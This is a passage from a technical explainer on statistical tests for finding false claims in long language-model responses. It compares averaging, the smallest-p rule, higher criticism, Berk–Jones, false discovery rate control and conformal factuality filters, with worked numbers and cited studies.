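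In the normal model, an AUROC of 0.80 corresponds to a separation of only 1.2, and an AUROC of 0.98 corresponds to a separation of 3. At a separation of 1.2, the average and the smallest-p rule both have about 7% power to detect two false claims in a response with 200 claims. At the same separation, with 20 false claims in 2,000, the average has 13% power and the smallest-p rule has 9%. For the 2,000-claim response, the two rules have equal power, 17%, at a separation of about 1.6.

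The smallest-p rule therefore has a large advantage only if the checker can rate some false claims as more suspicious than nearly all the true ones. With a weak checker and few errors, neither rule works well. Higher criticism also looks for a surplus of moderately suspicious claims, and is meant to handle cases between those that suit each rule.

### Averages and extremes in experiments

Bouchard and colleagues also compared ways of combining claim scores into one score per response. Averaging predicted a response's overall factuality best, and using the lowest confidence score instead reduced the correlation by 0.10 to 0.17 on average. This is compatible with the calculations, because the task was to estimate the share of correct claims rather than to detect whether a response contained any false ones. The models got between 65% and 79% of their claims right, so nearly every response would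 have contained errors, leaving few error-free responses to distinguish them from. Bouchard and colleagues note that the minimum may be preferable in high-risk uses, where flagging any unsupported claim matters more than estimating the average.

Fujikawa and Sato (2026) ran a closer test of detection in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*. They trained detectors on a language model's internal states, the numbers it computes for each token (a word or part of a word) as it writes. One detector extracts 256 features from each token and averages each feature over the response, while the other keeps each feature's highest value. Each detector then gives the response a single score, which the researchers compared with GPT-5 mini's label for whether the response contained a hallucination.

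Three models each wrote shorter answers (up to 256 tokens) and longer ones (up to 1,024) to LongFact prompts. The maximum beat the average in all six combinations of model and length. For Mistral-Nemo, its lead in AUROC grew from 8.1 points to 12.1 as the mean length rose from 237 tokens to 922. For the larger of the two LLaMA models, the lead grew from 2.8 points to 4.6. For the smaller one, it fell from 1.3 to 1.0, but that model's answers only doubled in length.

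This is the direction expected from the calculations, but the evidence is limited. Fujikawa and Sato warn that the prompts and the share of hallucinated responses also changed between the two settings. For Mistral-Nemo, there were only 69 hallucinated responses to train on at the longer setting, and GPT-5 mini judged the answers from memory. The detectors also take the maximum of each feature separately, which is not the same as finding the most suspicious claim.

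Their tests on short answers support the point about checker quality, that an extreme value is useful only if the thing being measured distinguishes errors well. Taking the maximum of the raw internal states worked worse than averaging in nine of twelve settings, but after feature extraction the maximum worked better in all twelve.

### Checkers that only say yes or no

Many checkers return a verdict for each claim but no score. Suppose one flags 90% of false claims (its sensitivity) and 5% of true ones. In a report with 200 claims, two of them false, it produces an average of 1.8 correct flags and 9.9 false ones. About 85% of its flags are wrong, even though it judges 95% of all claims correctly.

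Real checkers may miss more unsupported claims than these assumed rates suggest. From a human review of 401 claims, *VeriFastScore* (2025) estimates that its checker misjudged 8.5%, and that 76% of those mistakes were unsupported claims marked as supported. The checker thus wrongly passed about 6.5% of all claims and wrongly flagged about 2%. If we assume for illustration that 30% of the claims were unsupported, the checker missed more than a fifth of them and flagged about 3% of the supported ones. The review covered only 21 responses, so these rates are rough.

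The simplest alarm rule for such a checker is to reject any response with at least one flagged claim. With a false-alarm rate of 5% per claim, this rule rejects 64% of clean responses with 20 claims (1 − 0.95²⁰) and over 99.99% of clean reports with 200. At a rate of 3%, it would still reject 99.8% of the clean 200-claim reports.

Actual flag rates can be even higher. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) applies two checkers to 2,000 claims from Reddit Answers, Reddit's AI search tool. MiniCheck, a fact-checking model, flagged 28.8% as unsupported, and a language-model judge flagged 11.0%. If flags were independent across claims, MiniCheck would flag at least one claim in 99.9% of 20-claim answers, and the judge would in 90%. Both checkers flagged 8.7% of claims, so requiring them to agree would still flag 84% of answers. Some of the flags are surely right, but when nearly every answer sets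 off the alarm, an editor can't use it to decide which answers to send back.

To hold false alarms at 5% for a clean 200-claim report, the checker could flag only about 0.026% of true claims, or one in 3,900. An any-flag rule with that cutoff is almost exactly the smallest-p rule. A checker that returns scores can be made this strict by adjusting its cutoff, which isn't possible if it returns only yes or no. The stricter cutoff catches fewer false claims, about 32% of them in the model with a separation of 3.

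### Counting the flags

The remaining option is to count the flags and ask whether there are too many. Donoho and Jin tell a story from the statistician John Tukey about a young scientist who runs 250 tests and is excited to find 11 significant at the 5% level. A senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey's score for the whole body of tests is

**√n × (share flagged − 0.05) / √(0.05 × 0.95)**

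The score measures how many standard deviations the count lies above the count expected by chance. Tukey suggested treating a score of 2 or more as significant. The young scientist's score is −0.43.

For the 200-claim report, the expected number of flags rises from 10 if every claim is true to 11.7 if two are false. The standard deviation of the count is 3.1, so this is a rise of only 0.55 standard deviations. An alarm set to go off at 16 or more flags would go off for 4.4% of reports with no false claims and 11% of those with two. Counting flags is about as weak a test as averaging the scores.

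When 20 of 2,000 claims are false, the expected number of flags rises by 17 and the standard deviation of the count is 9.7, so counting flags has a power of about 54%. Counting flags therefore also gains power as a response grows if the share of false claims stays fixed, but the smallest-p rule reaches 96% power on the same report.

### What a verdict throws away

The yes/no checker in this example is nearly the same as the graded checker in the model. If a checker with a separation of 3 flags every claim that scores above 1.645, it flags 5% of true claims and 91% of false ones. In the 200-claim report, counting its flags gives a power of about 11%, while applying the smallest-p rule to its scores gives 55%. The loss of power comes entirely from reducing the scores to yes/no verdicts.

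A claim gets the same flag whether it scores just above the threshold of 1.645 or far above it. In the model, a score of 1.7 is about twice as likely to come from a given false claim as from a given true one. A score of 3 is 90 times as likely, and a score of 4 is 1,800 times as likely. On average, about ten of the 198 true claims score above 1.645, but only 0.27 score above 3, compared with one of the two false claims. The high scores hold most of the evidence, but counting flags gives each of them no more weight than any of the ten or so ordinary false alarms.

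Claims that a checker passes also differ in how likely they are to be wrong, and a second judge can help identify the riskier ones. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a blind expert review of 100 claims that an automatic verifier had accepted. Of the claims that a second judge disputed, 27.3% were wrong, compared with 2.2% of those drawn at random. The review found only five errors in total, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

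Many checkers could provide graded scores with little extra work, for example by saving the probabilities behind each true-or-false label. A user could then set the cutoff to suit the report's length, as long as the scores still differ among the most suspicious claims. If a checker gives the same top score to one true claim in a hundred, the smallest p-value it can produce is about 0.01, and the smallest-p rule would never raise an alarm in a report of 200 claims.

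## Testing whether anything is false: higher criticism and its rivals

Higher criticism (HC) is a test for responses in which several claims look somewhat suspicious but none stands out. When a long response contains only one or two false claims, HC has no theoretical advantage over the smallest-p rule, and two of its common versions can barely detect them.

### A count of flags at every cutoff

In notes for a 1976 Princeton course, Tukey introduced the score for counting flags at a 5% cutoff. He borrowed the name "higher criticism" from a school of Biblical scholarship. In *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*, Donoho and Jin (2004) proposed calculating the score at every cutoff, usually up to 50%, and keeping the highest value.

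Only the p-values themselves need to serve as cutoffs. If p is the jth smallest of n p-values, then a cutoff of p flags j claims, and the score is

**HC at rank j = √n × (j/n − p) / √(p(1 − p))**

In a response with no false claims, j/n and p are about equal, because a fraction p of true claims have p-values of p or less. The score is high when a larger fraction of the claims have p-values that low.

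Some researchers use a second form, with j/n in place of p in the denominator. Donoho and Jin use it in their 2015 review to choose which measurements a classifier should rely on, and Kashtan and Kipnis (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach for Detecting Edits in AI-Generated Text*, use it to look for edited sentences. The two forms give very different results for the invented report with two false claims in 200:

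| Rank j | p-value | j/n | Score, first form | Score, second form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.005 | 6.93 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.010 | 6.79 | 1.36 |
| 3 | 0.003 | 0.015 | 3.10 | 1.40 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.025 | −0.41 | −0.45 |

At rank 1, for example, j/n − p is 0.0049 and √n is 14.14. Dividing their product by √(0.0001 × 0.9999), or about 0.01, gives 6.93. If the other 195 p-values are spread about evenly between 0.03 and 1, no later rank gives a higher value, so the HC score in the first form is about 6.9. In the second form, the score is about 1.4.

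To find out how high a score has to be to raise an alarm, Donoho and Jin simulated 100,000 sets of p-values with no signal. For sets of 1,000, the first form exceeded 4.77 in 5% of cases. This threshold hardly changed for sets of up to 125,000, so it should be close for 200. The first form therefore raises an alarm on the report, and so does the smallest-p rule, since 200 × 0.0001 is only 0.02.

### A ceiling on the second form

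The second form's score of 1.4 is almost as high as two false claims can make it. Suppose the checker is so sure about the j most suspicious claims that their p-values are practically zero. The numerator is then √n × j/n, and the score at rank j is

**√n × (j/n) / √((j/n)(1 − j/n)) = √(j/(1 − j/n))**

When higher criticism computes the standard error from each p-value's rank, the score at each rank has a ceiling, however small the p-values are. In a report with 200 claims, the ceiling is 1.00 for the smallest p-value and 1.42 for the second smallest.

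The alarm level has to be higher than that. In a clean report of 200 claims, the score at rank 50 alone exceeds 1.6 about 5% of the time, so a test that takes the maximum over many ranks needs a level above 1.6 to keep false alarms at 5%. Two false claims therefore cannot trigger the second form by themselves, however blatant they are. An alarm would also require unusually low p-values among the true claims. An alarm level of 2 would require at least four blatant false claims, and a level of 3 would require at least nine.

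The first form has no such ceiling. Its denominator shrinks along with the p-value, so a single claim can produce an arbitrarily high score if its p-value is low enough. Anyone who uses HC to look for a handful of false claims should check which form the software calculates.

### The heavy tail and its remedy

The same property makes the first form erratic on clean responses. Among n true claims with independent p-values, the smallest p-value is about E/n, where E is exponentially distributed with mean 1. The rank-1 score is then about 1/√E − √E, which exceeds a large value t with probability roughly 1/t². About 1% of clean responses therefore score above 10, and about 0.1% score above 30. In the simulations, the alarm level for sets of 1,000 rose from 4.77 at a 5% false-alarm rate to 10.08 at 1% and 30.27 at 0.1%.

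Most of these false alarms come from the smallest p-value alone, which accounts for about four percentage points of the 5% at a level of 4.77. The first form is therefore similar to the smallest-p rule. In a report with 200 claims, it raises an alarm whenever the smallest p-value is below about 0.0002, while the smallest-p rule raises one below 0.00025.

HC can also raise an alarm based on p-values other than the smallest. For example, two p-values of 0.0007 give a score of 4.97, although neither is low enough for the smallest-p rule. But HC needs a slightly lower p-value than that rule to raise an alarm from a single claim, which offsets most of this gain. With two false claims in 200 and a separation of 3, HC's power is within a few percentage points of the smallest-p rule's 55%.

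Donoho and Jin recommend a modified version that ignores p-values below 1/n. This makes the tail much thinner and lowers the 5% alarm level for sets of 1,000 to 3.17. For the invented report, however, 1/n is 0.005, so the modified version ignores the three smallest p-values, including those of both false claims. The highest remaining score is about zero.

A variant of the modification keeps these claims in the count but allows no cutoff below 1/n. Three claims in the report have p-values of 0.005 or less, where one would be expected by chance, so the score at that cutoff is about 2.0. The score exceeds 3.17 only if there are at least five such claims. With two false claims, at least three true ones would also need p-values this low, which happens in only about 8% of reports. Li and Fithian (2020), in *Optimality of the max test for detecting sparse signals*, describe this variant as essentially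 powerless when there are only one or two very strong signals.

### The sparse mixture model

The modification makes more sense for the problem HC was designed to solve, in which most of the evidence lies outside the smallest p-values. Statisticians study that problem with a sparse mixture model. Each of n claims is false with probability n^(−β), and scores follow the same normal model as before, with separation δ = √(2r log n), where log is the natural logarithm.

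The exponent β describes how rare false claims are, and r describes how high they score. The expected number of false claims is n^(1 − β), which is √n when β is 1/2 and only a handful when β is close to 1. The highest score among n true claims is roughly √(2 log n), or 3.3 for 200 claims. False claims score that high on average when r is 1, and half as high when r is 1/4.

The share of false claims and the separation both vary with n, which keeps the problem difficult as n grows. If both were fixed, almost any method would succeed once n was large enough.

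The mathematicians Yuri Ingster and Jiashun Jin independently found the line between the possible and the impossible in this model, according to Kotekal (2021), in *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection*. This detection boundary is

**r = β − 1/2, for β between 1/2 and 3/4**

**r = (1 − √(1 − β))², for β between 3/4 and 1**

If r is above the boundary, some test has false-alarm and miss rates that both approach zero as n grows. If r is below it, no test does better than guessing in the limit of large n.

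The theoretical guarantee of success applies to the likelihood ratio test, which compares how probable the scores are with and without false claims. This test requires knowing β and r in advance, and nobody checking a response knows either. Donoho and Jin proved that HC succeeds everywhere above the boundary without requiring either value. *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (Cai and Wu, 2012) extended this result well beyond normally distributed signals.

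### Which claims hold the evidence

The boundary follows from choosing the best cutoff. Suppose k claims are false and a test counts the claims that score above z. Leaving out factors that change slowly with n, the false claims add about k × exp(−(z − δ)²/2) to the count, while the number of true claims above z varies randomly by about √n × exp(−z²/4). The ratio of the first quantity to the second is highest at z = 2δ, where it equals (k/√n) × exp(δ²/2).

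The best cutoff is therefore twice as high as the average false claim's score. Few false claims score that high, but as the score rises, true claims become rare faster than false ones do. For a checker with a separation of 1.2, the best cutoff is 2.4, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.008. In a report with 200 claims, one or two true claims would also pass it.

Setting the ratio equal to 1 gives the separation at which the false claims start to stand out:

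**δ = √(log(n/k²))**

This is the first part of the boundary, r = β − 1/2, in terms of claims.

If 2δ is larger than √(2 log n), going out that far gains nothing, because true claims almost never score above √(2 log n). The best cutoff then stays there, and detection requires at least one false claim to pass it. That happens when δ exceeds

**δ = √(2 log n) − √(2 log k)**

which is the second part of the boundary.

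The smallest-p rule always uses a cutoff near √(2 log n), so it needs the second of these separations. When β is 3/4 or more, meaning there are at most n^(1/4) false claims, no test can work with a smaller separation. HC has a theoretical advantage only when β is between 1/2 and 3/4, where it can use a lower cutoff. Since n^(1/4) is about 3.8 for 200 claims and 6.7 for 2,000, HC has no theoretical advantage over the smallest-p rule for up to three false claims in 200 or six in 2,000.

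Tests based on sums fail for all β between 1/2 and 1. The signal of the average is kδ/√n, and δ grows only as fast as √(log n), so the signal vanishes when k is far below √n. Fisher's method, which combines p-values by adding up −2 log p over all claims, also fails in this range. In the invented report, the two false claims add 34 to Fisher's total, compared with about 4 for two true claims. The difference of 30 is only slightly more than the total's standard deviation of 28, so the method would probably miss the false claims.

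Counting flags at one fixed cutoff has the same weakness. *Asymptotics of higher criticism via Gaussian approximation* (Qiu, 2025) calculates the boundary for single cutoffs of the form n^(−s). Such a cutoff works only if β is at most (1 + s)/2. Otherwise the random variation in the number of flagged true claims exceeds the total number of false claims, so even flagging every false claim wouldn't help. A constant cutoff such as 5% corresponds to s = 0, so it fails for every β above 1/2.

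Qiu also found that HC loses much of its power for very sparse signals if it excludes the smallest cutoffs. For example, if it uses none below n^(−1/2), it is useless for β above 3/4. Ignoring only p-values below 1/n does not reduce its power in theory, because the number of false claims, n^(1 − β), eventually becomes large for any β below 1, and enough of them then have p-values just above 1/n. This reasoning does not apply to a response with exactly two false claims, because that number does not grow with n.

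### The boundary in numbers of claims

The table translates the boundary into separations for particular responses.

| Claims | False claims | β | Boundary for HC | Boundary for the smallest-p rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 0.87 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 2,000 | 2 | 0.91 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 200 | 10 | 0.57 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.67 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 0.61 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

With two false claims, the two boundaries are identical, and the required separation rises slowly as the response gets longer. With more false claims, higher criticism's boundary is lower, but only by 0.1 to 0.3.

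If a fixed share of claims is false, β falls as a response gets longer. At a 1% share, the smallest-p rule is as good as HC up to about 460 claims. HC has the lower detection boundary from there to 10,000 claims, where the number of false claims reaches √n and sums begin to work too. At a 5% share, HC has the lower boundary from about 54 to 400 claims. Many deep-research reports would fall in that range at the error rates measured in 2025, although a theory about very large n is a poor guide to what happens with 54 claims.

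### How far to trust the boundary

These asymptotic separations describe the limit as n grows, and they are far too optimistic at realistic lengths. At the boundary for two false claims, the smallest-p rule has only about 20% power, both at 200 claims and at 2,000. To catch half of such reports, it needs a separation of 2.9 at 200 claims and 3.5 at 2,000, well above the boundary values of 2.1 and 2.7.

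The optimism is just as great where HC has its theoretical advantage. With 20 false claims in 2,000 and a separation of 1.27, on HC's boundary, the false claims raise the expected score by about 0.6 at the best cutoff, far below any usable alarm level. A checker with an AUROC of 0.80, which corresponds to a separation of 1.2, would do no better.

Donoho and Jin give a more extreme example. They set β to 1/2 and r to 0.05. At that β, every positive r is above the boundary. With a million observations, the expected score at the best cutoff is 1.64, while their approximate alarm level is 2.29. With ten billion observations, the expected score rises to 2.29, but the alarm level rises to 2.50.

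HC can work well when there is enough data. In their simulation with stronger signals, 1,000 of a million observations were shifted up by about 2.04, and the HC scores with and without these signals were clearly different. The calculated power in this case is about 65% for the average, about 42% for the smallest-p rule, and about 90% for HC even if it used only its best cutoff.

A million claims equals 5,000 reports with 200 claims each, so HC might be more useful for testing whether a large collection of reports contains any false claims than for testing one report. But the calibration would have to be very accurate, because a small mismatch between the calibration claims and the true claims in the reports would also produce a surplus of low p-values.

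### False claims that differ in strength

The model gives every false claim the same separation. This is unlikely to hold for text, where a wrong birth year may be easier for a checker to spot than a slightly overstated conclusion. Li and Fithian studied a more general model in which the strength of each signal varies at random. They proved that the smallest-p rule then matches the best possible boundary for every β above 1/2, provided that very strong signals are at least as common as in a normal distribution. HC's advantage over the smallest-p rule comes from the assumption that all signals are equally strong. When strengths vary, a few signals are much stronger than the rest, and the smallest-p rule can detect that false claims are present from just one of them.

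Li and Fithian also ran simulations with 50,000 observations. When signal strengths followed an exponential-type distribution and β was above 0.5, HC and the smallest-p rule had very similar power, while the version of HC without small cutoffs had very little. When β was 0.3 or less, the sum of squares had more power than either HC or the smallest-p rule. They conclude that when HC beats the smallest-p rule, there are probably enough signals for the sum of squares to do better still.

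They suggest a simple, practical combination of the smallest-p rule and the sum of squares, with a 2.5% false-alarm rate for each. In their simulations, the combination did about as well as HC or better at every level of sparsity. It would raise an alarm on the invented report, since 0.02 is below 0.025.

Checkers may also differ from the model in how they score true claims. If a checker sometimes retrieves the wrong page, it will give a few true claims extremely high suspicion scores. Arias-Castro and Ying (2018), in *Detection of Sparse Mixtures*, found that HC does not reach the detection boundary when scores without a signal, here those of true claims, follow a power law, in which extreme values are fairly common. A scan statistic, which looks for an interval containing more scores than expected, does reach the boundary.

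Claims can also differ in how easy they are to check. Chan (2023), in *Thresholding the Higher Criticism Test Statistic for Optimality in a Heterogeneous Setting*, studied tests with different amounts of data and found that HC is not optimal if it includes them all. Restricting it to the tests with enough data restores its optimality, and a similar restriction improves the smallest-p rule. By analogy, a checker might do better to test only the claims for which it found good evidence, though it would then never detect errors in the others.

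### Correlated claims

Dependence between claims harms HC more than the smallest-p rule, whose limit on false alarms holds however the claims are related. Li and Fithian warn that HC can raise far too many false alarms even when correlations are very slight. If every pair of scores in a clean 200-claim report again has a correlation of 0.05, the standard deviation of the number of flags at a 5% cutoff is about 1.8 times what it would be with independent scores. HC would treat much of that extra variation as evidence of false claims.

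Kashtan and Kipnis note that correlation only between nearby claims has relatively little effect on HC's alarm level. They recommend estimating the level from complete documents that contain no signal, if enough are available, because this accounts for whatever dependence such documents have. For fact-checking, that would mean collecting many long responses in which every claim is true, which would be expensive. The smallest-p rule doesn't need such a collection.

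### Berk–Jones and the value of a pair

In the invented report, HC gives its highest score to the smallest p-value, although the two smallest together are stronger evidence. About 2% of clean reports with 200 claims have a p-value of 0.0001 or less, but only 0.3% have two of 0.0004 or less. HC scores the smallest p-value at 6.93 and the two smallest together at 6.79 because its formula assumes that the number of flags is normally distributed, which is a poor approximation when chance would produce far less than one flag on average.

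The Berk–Jones test, which dates from 1979, uses a likelihood ratio instead. With t for j/n, its score at rank j is

**n × [t log(t/p) + (1 − t) log((1 − t)/(1 − p))]**

and the test takes the highest value over the ranks. For the invented report, this gives 2.9 at rank 1, 4.5 at rank 2 and 2.4 at rank 3, so the pair comes out on top. Donoho and Jin proved that Berk–Jones has the same detection boundary as HC. Li and Siegmund (2014), in *Higher criticism*, found that it has better power than HC over a broad range of sample sizes, and that HC's normal approximation can cost it a lot of power except when there are very few signals.

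Newer tests combine p-values by giving nearly all the weight to the smallest ones. One, the Pareto combination test, is in effect a smoothed version of the smallest-p rule. In simulations in *On the universal calibration of heavy-tailed combination tests* (2025), it performed slightly better than the smallest-p rule when there were many signals of varying strength, and was indistinguishable from it when a few signals were extremely strong.

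Looking for a pair can also reduce the number of calibration claims needed. Suppose an alarm goes off only if the two most suspicious claims, out of 200 in the response and 700 calibration claims known to be true, both come from the response. If the response has no false claims and its claims are similar to the calibration claims, the chance of a false alarm is (200/900) × (199/899), or 4.9%. A rule based only on the most suspicious claim needs about 3,800 calibration claims to reach 5%. The pair rule would probably catch the invented report, but it would usually miss a report with only one false claim. It also requires the checker to rate both false claims as more suspicious than all 700 true ones.

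## Pointing to the false claims: false discovery rate control

To correct a report, an editor needs to know which claims are suspect. Procedures that control the false discovery rate (FDR) produce a list of suspect claims and limit the expected share of true claims on it. This list requires a better checker than detecting that the report contains false claims does, and a longer report doesn't make the list easier to produce.

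### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published the standard procedure in 1995. The user chooses a limit q for the FDR, such as 10%, and sorts the n p-values from smallest to largest. In the form that Donoho and Jin give, the next step is to find the largest rank j at which the jth smallest p-value satisfies

**p ≤ q × j/n**

The procedure flags the claims at ranks 1 to j. With a limit of 10%, the invented report of 200 claims gives:

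| Rank j | p-value | Cutoff (0.1 × j/200) | Estimated share of true claims among the first j | The claim is in fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 2% | false |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.0010 | 4% | false |
| 3 | 0.003 | 0.0015 | 20% | true |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.0020 | 100% | true |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.0025 | over 100% | true |

The second p-value is below its cutoff and no later one is, so the procedure flags the first two claims, which are the false ones. The fourth column shows where the cutoffs come from. Among 200 true claims, we would expect about 0.08 to have a p-value of 0.0004 or less (200 × 0.0004), which is 4% of the two claims flagged at that point. The procedure flags every claim down to the last one where this percentage is within the limit. Any limit from 4% to just under 20% flags the same two claims, and a limit of 20% also flags a true one.

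The procedure can flag a claim whose p-value misses its own cutoff if a claim further down the list meets its cutoff. If the two smallest p-values had been 0.0006 and 0.0008, the first would have missed its cutoff of 0.0005, but the second would have met its cutoff of 0.001, so the procedure would have flagged both.

If the p-values are independent, the expected share of true claims among the flagged ones is at most q. A report without flags counts as zero in this average. In a report with no false claims, every flag is wrong, so the chance of any flag is at most q. The procedure therefore also tests whether a report contains any false claims, and it flags at least one claim whenever the smallest-p rule at the same level does.

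Reports without flags count as zero in the false discovery rate, so in the lists an editor sees, the average share of wrong flags is higher than the limit. In the normal model with two false claims in 200 and a separation of 3, the procedure with a 10% limit flags something in about 67% of reports. In those reports, an average of 15% of the flags are wrong.

Song, Jin and Candès (2026), in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*, warn that the share of wrong flags in a single data set can be far above the average. They also note that the guarantee requires the user to fix q before seeing the data. An editor who gets two flags at 10% and then tries 20% to get more no longer has a valid limit. They instead propose upper bounds on the share of wrong flags that hold at every cutoff at once, with a chosen probability such as 90%. They compute these bounds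 by simulating the p-values of true claims, whose joint distribution depends only on the number of claims and the size of the calibration set. The bounds are more useful for long lists of flags than short ones. With two flags, the wrong share can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so a bound below 50% must mean both flags are right.

### Why location needs stronger signals than detection

In the normal model, a score of z is exp(δz − δ²/2) times as likely to come from a given false claim as from a given true one. But the report has about n/k true claims for every false one. A claim with that score is therefore more likely to be false than true only if

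**exp(δz − δ²/2) > n/k**

For two false claims in 200 and a separation of 3, this requires a score of about 3.0. A given false claim is 90 times as likely as a given true claim to score 3, but there are 99 true claims for each false one, so a claim with that score is about equally likely to be true or false.

The average false claim scores δ. Substituting δ for z shows how good the checker has to be for a typical false claim to meet this condition:

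**δ = √(2 log(n/k))**

In the sparse mixture model, the boundary for identifying the false claims is the line r = β. When the separation is smaller, the true claims that look as suspicious as a typical false claim outnumber the false claims. Detection can still succeed because it requires only a surplus of suspicious claims or one extreme score.

Flagging all the false claims and nothing else is harder still. The lowest-scoring false claim then has to score above the highest-scoring true one. The highest of n true scores is roughly √(2 log n), and the lowest of k false scores is roughly δ − √(2 log k), so the separation has to be at least

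**δ = √(2 log n) + √(2 log k)**

which is the line r = (1 + √(1 − β))². The table compares these separations with the detection boundary.

| Claims | False claims | Detecting that any are false | Finding a useful share of them | Flagging exactly the right ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| 2,000 | 2 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 6.3 |

If the number of false claims stays at two, a longer report makes all three tasks harder. If 1% of the claims are false, a longer report makes detection easier but doesn't make it easier for an editor to find a useful share of the errors, because that difficulty depends only on the ratio of true claims to false ones. Producing an exact list becomes much harder, since more true claims might score high and more false claims might score low.

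These formulas describe very large n, but they are a reasonable guide at 200 claims. With a separation of 3, the two false claims are the two most suspicious in about 38% of reports. With a separation of 4.4, a cutoff at a score of 3.26 flags exactly the two false claims in about 69% of reports.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure follows the same pattern. With a 10% limit and a separation of 3, it finds about 44% of the false claims when there are two in 200, but only 21% when there are two in 2,000. It finds a little over a third when there are 20 in 2,000. The smallest-p rule detects 96% of reports with 20 false claims in 2,000, so an editor would nearly always know that the report contained errors but would typically get a list of about seven of the 20.

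With a weaker checker, the list is practically empty. If 1% of a report's claims are false and the checker's separation is 1.2 (an AUROC of 0.80), a claim needs a score of about 4.4 before it is more likely to be false than true. Fewer than one false claim in 1,000 scores that high.

Donoho and Jin describe the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure as a method for rare but strong signals. When signals are rare and weak, it still keeps the FDR within its limit but makes very few discoveries. A looser limit allows more discoveries, but a larger share of them are false. Donoho and Jin calculated this share for a related problem, choosing which measurements a classifier should use. As n grows, the FDR of the best cutoff for that problem approaches zero only if r is above β. When r is between β/3 and β, the FDR approaches (β − r)/2r, which is more than one half at the detection boundary for two false claims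 in 200.

### True claims flagged or false claims kept

FDR control can also limit the share of false claims among those that a filter keeps. This is easy to confuse with limiting wrong flags, because the same procedure can do either. It limits wrong flags when it tests the hypothesis that each claim is true. To limit errors in the remaining text, it instead tests the hypothesis that each claim is false and keeps the claims for which it rejects that hypothesis. Conformal selection, which *Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates* (Zhu and Simeone, 2026) reviews and extends, takes the second approach. It selects items that probably meet a requirement, such as drug candidates worth testing, and limits the share of selected items that do not.

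Limiting false claims to 10% of the kept claims gives no protection when only 1% of a report's claims are false. A report with two false claims out of 200 meets this limit before the filter removes anything, and would still meet it with 20 false claims.

Such limits make more sense for text full of errors. In one test, *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) set the limit at 30% for 3,528 claims from short answers by GPT-5.4-nano. The method stayed within that limit and kept 31.8% of the claims, but nearly three in ten of those it kept could still have been wrong.

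A useful limit has to be well below the text's existing error rate. In the normal model, a checker with a separation of 3 can remove 90% of the false claims while removing about 4% of the true ones. The share of false claims then falls from 1% to about 0.1%. To remove as many false claims, a checker with a separation of 1.2 has to remove 53% of the true ones, and the share falls only to about 0.2%. With either checker, about 19% of reports that began with two false claims would still contain at least one.

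### Conformal factuality

An editor who wants the published text to have no errors needs a limit on the chance that any false claim remains. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, designed a filter with such a limit. It uses N calibration responses in which people have labelled every claim, and a checker that gives each claim a confidence score, where higher means more likely to be true.

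For each calibration response, the filter records the highest confidence score of any false claim. Deleting every claim with that score or lower would have removed all the false claims in that response. The filter sorts the N recorded scores from lowest to highest. For a 90% guarantee, the cutoff is the score at rank 0.9 × (N + 1), rounded up. The filter deletes every claim in a new response that scores at or below the cutoff.

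The reasoning is the same as for p-values. If the new response is similar to the calibration responses, its highest false score is equally likely to have any of the N + 1 ranks. There is then at least a 90% chance that this score is at or below the cutoff, which means that no false claim remains. A response with no claims left also counts as a success.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the filter on 50 GPT-4 answers from each of three data sets. Its confidence score for a claim was the number of times the claim reappeared in five more answers to the same question. Removing around half of the claims raised the share of biographies with no false claims from about 25% to about 80%. On questions people had typed into Google, removing a quarter of the claims raised the share of error-free answers by about 15 percentage points.

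Later studies set stricter targets and had to remove more:

| Study | Text | Target chance of no false or unsupported claim | Claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohri and Hashimoto | GPT-4 biographies | 80% | about half |
| Cherian and colleagues | GPT-3.5 answers to medical questions | 90% | 24%, or 39% with better scores |
| Rehman and Yeh, multi-step search | Answers by two models on three question sets | 95% | 4% to 31% |
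| Rehman and Yeh, search agent | Answers by two models on three question sets | 95% | 11% to 43% |

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, raised the share of claims kept from 24% to 39% by learning the best weighted combination of four confidence scores. They also tried varying the guaranteed probability for each response so that the filter could keep at least 70% of the claims in most cases. For an answer about the shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee removed nearly everything, while a 63% guarantee kept almost the whole answer. Across the medical questions, the probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and closely matched the actual share of error-free answers. The confidence scores were much less informative on biographies, so Cherian and colleagues allowed up to three false claims per response there.

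In the two most recent studies, most of the apparent success comes from empty answers. Rehman and Yeh (2026) filtered answers that models had written after several rounds of search in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. At the 95% target, between 10% and 51% of the answers had any claims left. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) repeats the test with an agent that decides when to stop searching. For GPT-6 Luna on one question set, 65% of the answers were fully supported before filtering. At the 95% target, only 17% of the answers had any claims left, and 89% of those were fully supported. The filter therefore reduced the share of answers that were both non-empty and fully supported from 65% to about 15%, but the official success rate was about 98% because it counts empty answers as successes.

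The problem is partly that the scores in these two studies measure how similar a claim is to a retrieved passage, and a sentence with the wrong year is nearly as similar to the passage as one with the right year. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared other kinds of scores. Small models that judge whether a reference text supports a claim did as well as or better than large models asked for their confidence, with less than a hundredth of the computation. But strict targets often led to empty answers in the same study.

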